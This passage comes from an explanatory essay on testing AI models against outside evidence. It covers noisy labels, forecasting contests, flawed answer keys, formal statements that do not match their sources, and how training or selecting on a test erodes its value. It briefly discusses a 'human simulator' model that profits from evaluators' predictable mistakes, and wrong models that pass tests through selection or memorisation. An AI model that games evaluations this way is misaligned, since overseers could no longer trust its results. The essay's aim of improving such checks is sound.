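| 40% | 0.03 bits | about 400 |

To reach these numbers, the tester has to keep every candidate under consideration, raise or lower its probability after each answer, and use those probabilities to choose the next question. This is more efficient than the obvious way to handle unreliable labels, which is to ask each of the ten questions several times and take the majority answer. With 10% of labels wrong, the tester would have to ask each question nine times, for a total of 90.

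Both methods assume that each time a question is repeated, the new label has an independent chance of being right. But an expert who misunderstands beriberi will give the same wrong label nine times. The problem is worse if the wrong labels all favour one candidate, as evaluators' predictable mistakes favour the human simulator, because collecting more of them only makes the tester surer of the wrong candidate.

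The true account may also be missing from the list, and the search will still return a candidate. Nowak suggests dividing the questions into thirds. The first third goes to the search. The second goes to random questions, and the candidate with the fewest mistakes on them becomes a second winner. The last third goes to questions on which the two winners disagree. This guards against a badly chosen set of questions, but it can still only find the best candidate on the list.

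### Forecasts scored against events

Forecasting contests provide labels that no model could have memorised, because the events haven't happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a contest series for AI forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters then beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

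This is good evidence that the best bots forecast about as well as skilled people on questions of this type, but much weaker evidence that any particular bot has no systematic error. If a bot misunderstands a subject that makes up 2% of the questions, a contest with 297 questions will include only about six on that subject. Small errors in probability are also hard to detect. If a bot gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, about 64 independent forecasts would put the gap at two standard errors. If the events happen 88% of the time, reaching two standard errors takes more than 1,000 forecasts.

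The contest also covers only near-term events. The spring questions were due to be settled between January and May, so they provide little evidence about a bridge that will stand for thirty years. Adding more bots doesn't make a team more reliable either. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Comparisons of AI systems with human forecasters depend on when the people made their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, so the human score was partly an estimate, even though the events were real outside observations.

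### Answer keys that contain mistakes

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations supplied by specialists. Most would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Graders had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in each case.

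Comparing a model's answers with an answer key can therefore reveal mistakes in either. But these answers were rechecked because they differed. If the same wrong answer had appeared in both, it would have been marked correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The safest remedy is to recheck a random sample of the matching answers too, preferably by a different method.

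Different models can make the same mistake too. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged. If a tester had asked one model to check the other's answer, it might well have agreed.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Its result depends only on the text of the proof and the rules of logic, so it isn't an outside observation in the sense used here. It still establishes far more than a consistency probe does, because a valid derivation proves the formal statement. But it can't check whether that statement means what the person asking had in mind.

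Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about how densely equal spheres can be packed. One written version of the argument bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r,

where c could differ from one packing to another. The intended claim needed a single c for all packings. In symbols, the two differ only in whether "for every packing" comes before or after "there is a c". A checker would accept a correct proof of either.

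Kallel and El Louadi argue that a better checker could not close this gap. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, someone must first write the question formally, and it is then unclear whether that version is faithful. At some point a person has to read a formal sentence and judge what it means. They seem right that software cannot provide certainty, but it can still find many of the mismatches.

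*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Its maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't match their sources. When they audited a fixed set of 100, they found at least 14 mismatches. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. At that rate, a random sample of 20 statements has at least a 95% chance of including one that doesn't match its source.

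*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a competition question that asked for a possible solution, while its formal version required an additional one. Both versions were correct and provable, but they were different problems. The bridge model makes the same kind of mistake, because its answer is true of something other than what the person asked about.

Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. In one release of ten results from OpenAI, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements. But the statements relied on 218 custom definitions, and a specialist would have to compare each one with the standard definition. *AIProver* (2026) has its AI agent match each clause of the theorem with part of the formal statement, then look for anything in the formal statement that isn't in the theorem. An extra assumption is easy to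 miss and can make a hard theorem trivial.

It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. Whoever found the counterexample could not have adjusted the statement to suit it.

### Why training on a test weakens it

Suppose an honest model always passes a certain test, a wrong model passes 5% of the time, and half of all models are honest. A model that passes then has about a 95% chance of being honest. If developers train on the test until every model passes, a pass no longer distinguishes honest models from wrong ones, and the chance falls back to 50%. The observations are as accurate as before, but training has removed the wrong models that would have failed.

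Choosing between models has a similar effect, even if no model trains on the test. If a developer tries 20 wrong models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Problems are especially likely to lose their value as tests once their answers are published. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, many of which needed formulas from the research literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of that literature, so a model trained after the solutions appear might recall them. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the mathematicians had kept private. The organisers then published the problems, solutions and referees' reports, which lets others check the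 grading, but a later model's success on the same problems will be much less informative.

Training on outside observations can still be the best use for them. Drug levels from twenty children could correct the dosing model's exponent. The developers might train on the data from ten children and not look at the rest until they have finished changing the model. The remaining data would then test the revised model, as long as nobody kept adjusting it until it passed.

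### An order for the tests

If the tests are independent and the tester stops at the first failure, the cheapest order on average starts with the test that has the highest chance of finding an error per pound spent. Suppose changing the user costs £10 and finds an error 10% of the time, while a load test costs £10,000 and finds an error 50% of the time. Changing the user first costs £9,010 on average, compared with £10,005 for starting with the load test. The costs below are rough judgements, and a different order may be better for a particular model.

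| Test, in order | Cost | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Record dated forecasts, to score later | Minutes now, then months of waiting | Large errors about events of the kind that occur |
| Repeat, reword and cross-examine | Minutes | Errors that vary at random, but none of the five models |
| Change the user, then ask with no cues | A few fresh accounts | Answers that depend on the cues the tester changed |
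| Change the frame | Access to other apps and settings | A character that appears in only some of them |
| Ask questions with a trusted key, including ones people often get wrong | A carefully checked key | Errors on more than about 3/n of such questions |
| Inspect internal states and training records | Specialists and access to the model | Little alone, but it suggests which rival rules to compare |
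| Measure or intervene where the rival rules disagree | Highest, and sometimes dangerous | Rules that predicted a different result |

The tester records forecasts first because the rest of the work can go on while the outcomes are pending, and because nobody can alter a dated forecast after the event. New measurements come last because they are expensive and the earlier tests help the tester decide where to make them.

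The dosing model would pass most of the checks on this list. The first useful clue would come from the training records, which would lead the tester to ask whether the rule holds for children. Blood samples from a few children already taking the drug could answer this, because the drug level at any known dose shows how fast a child clears it. Doctors wouldn't have to give any child the model's dose. Until those results arrive, a hospital would be wise to use the model only for adults of ordinary weight.
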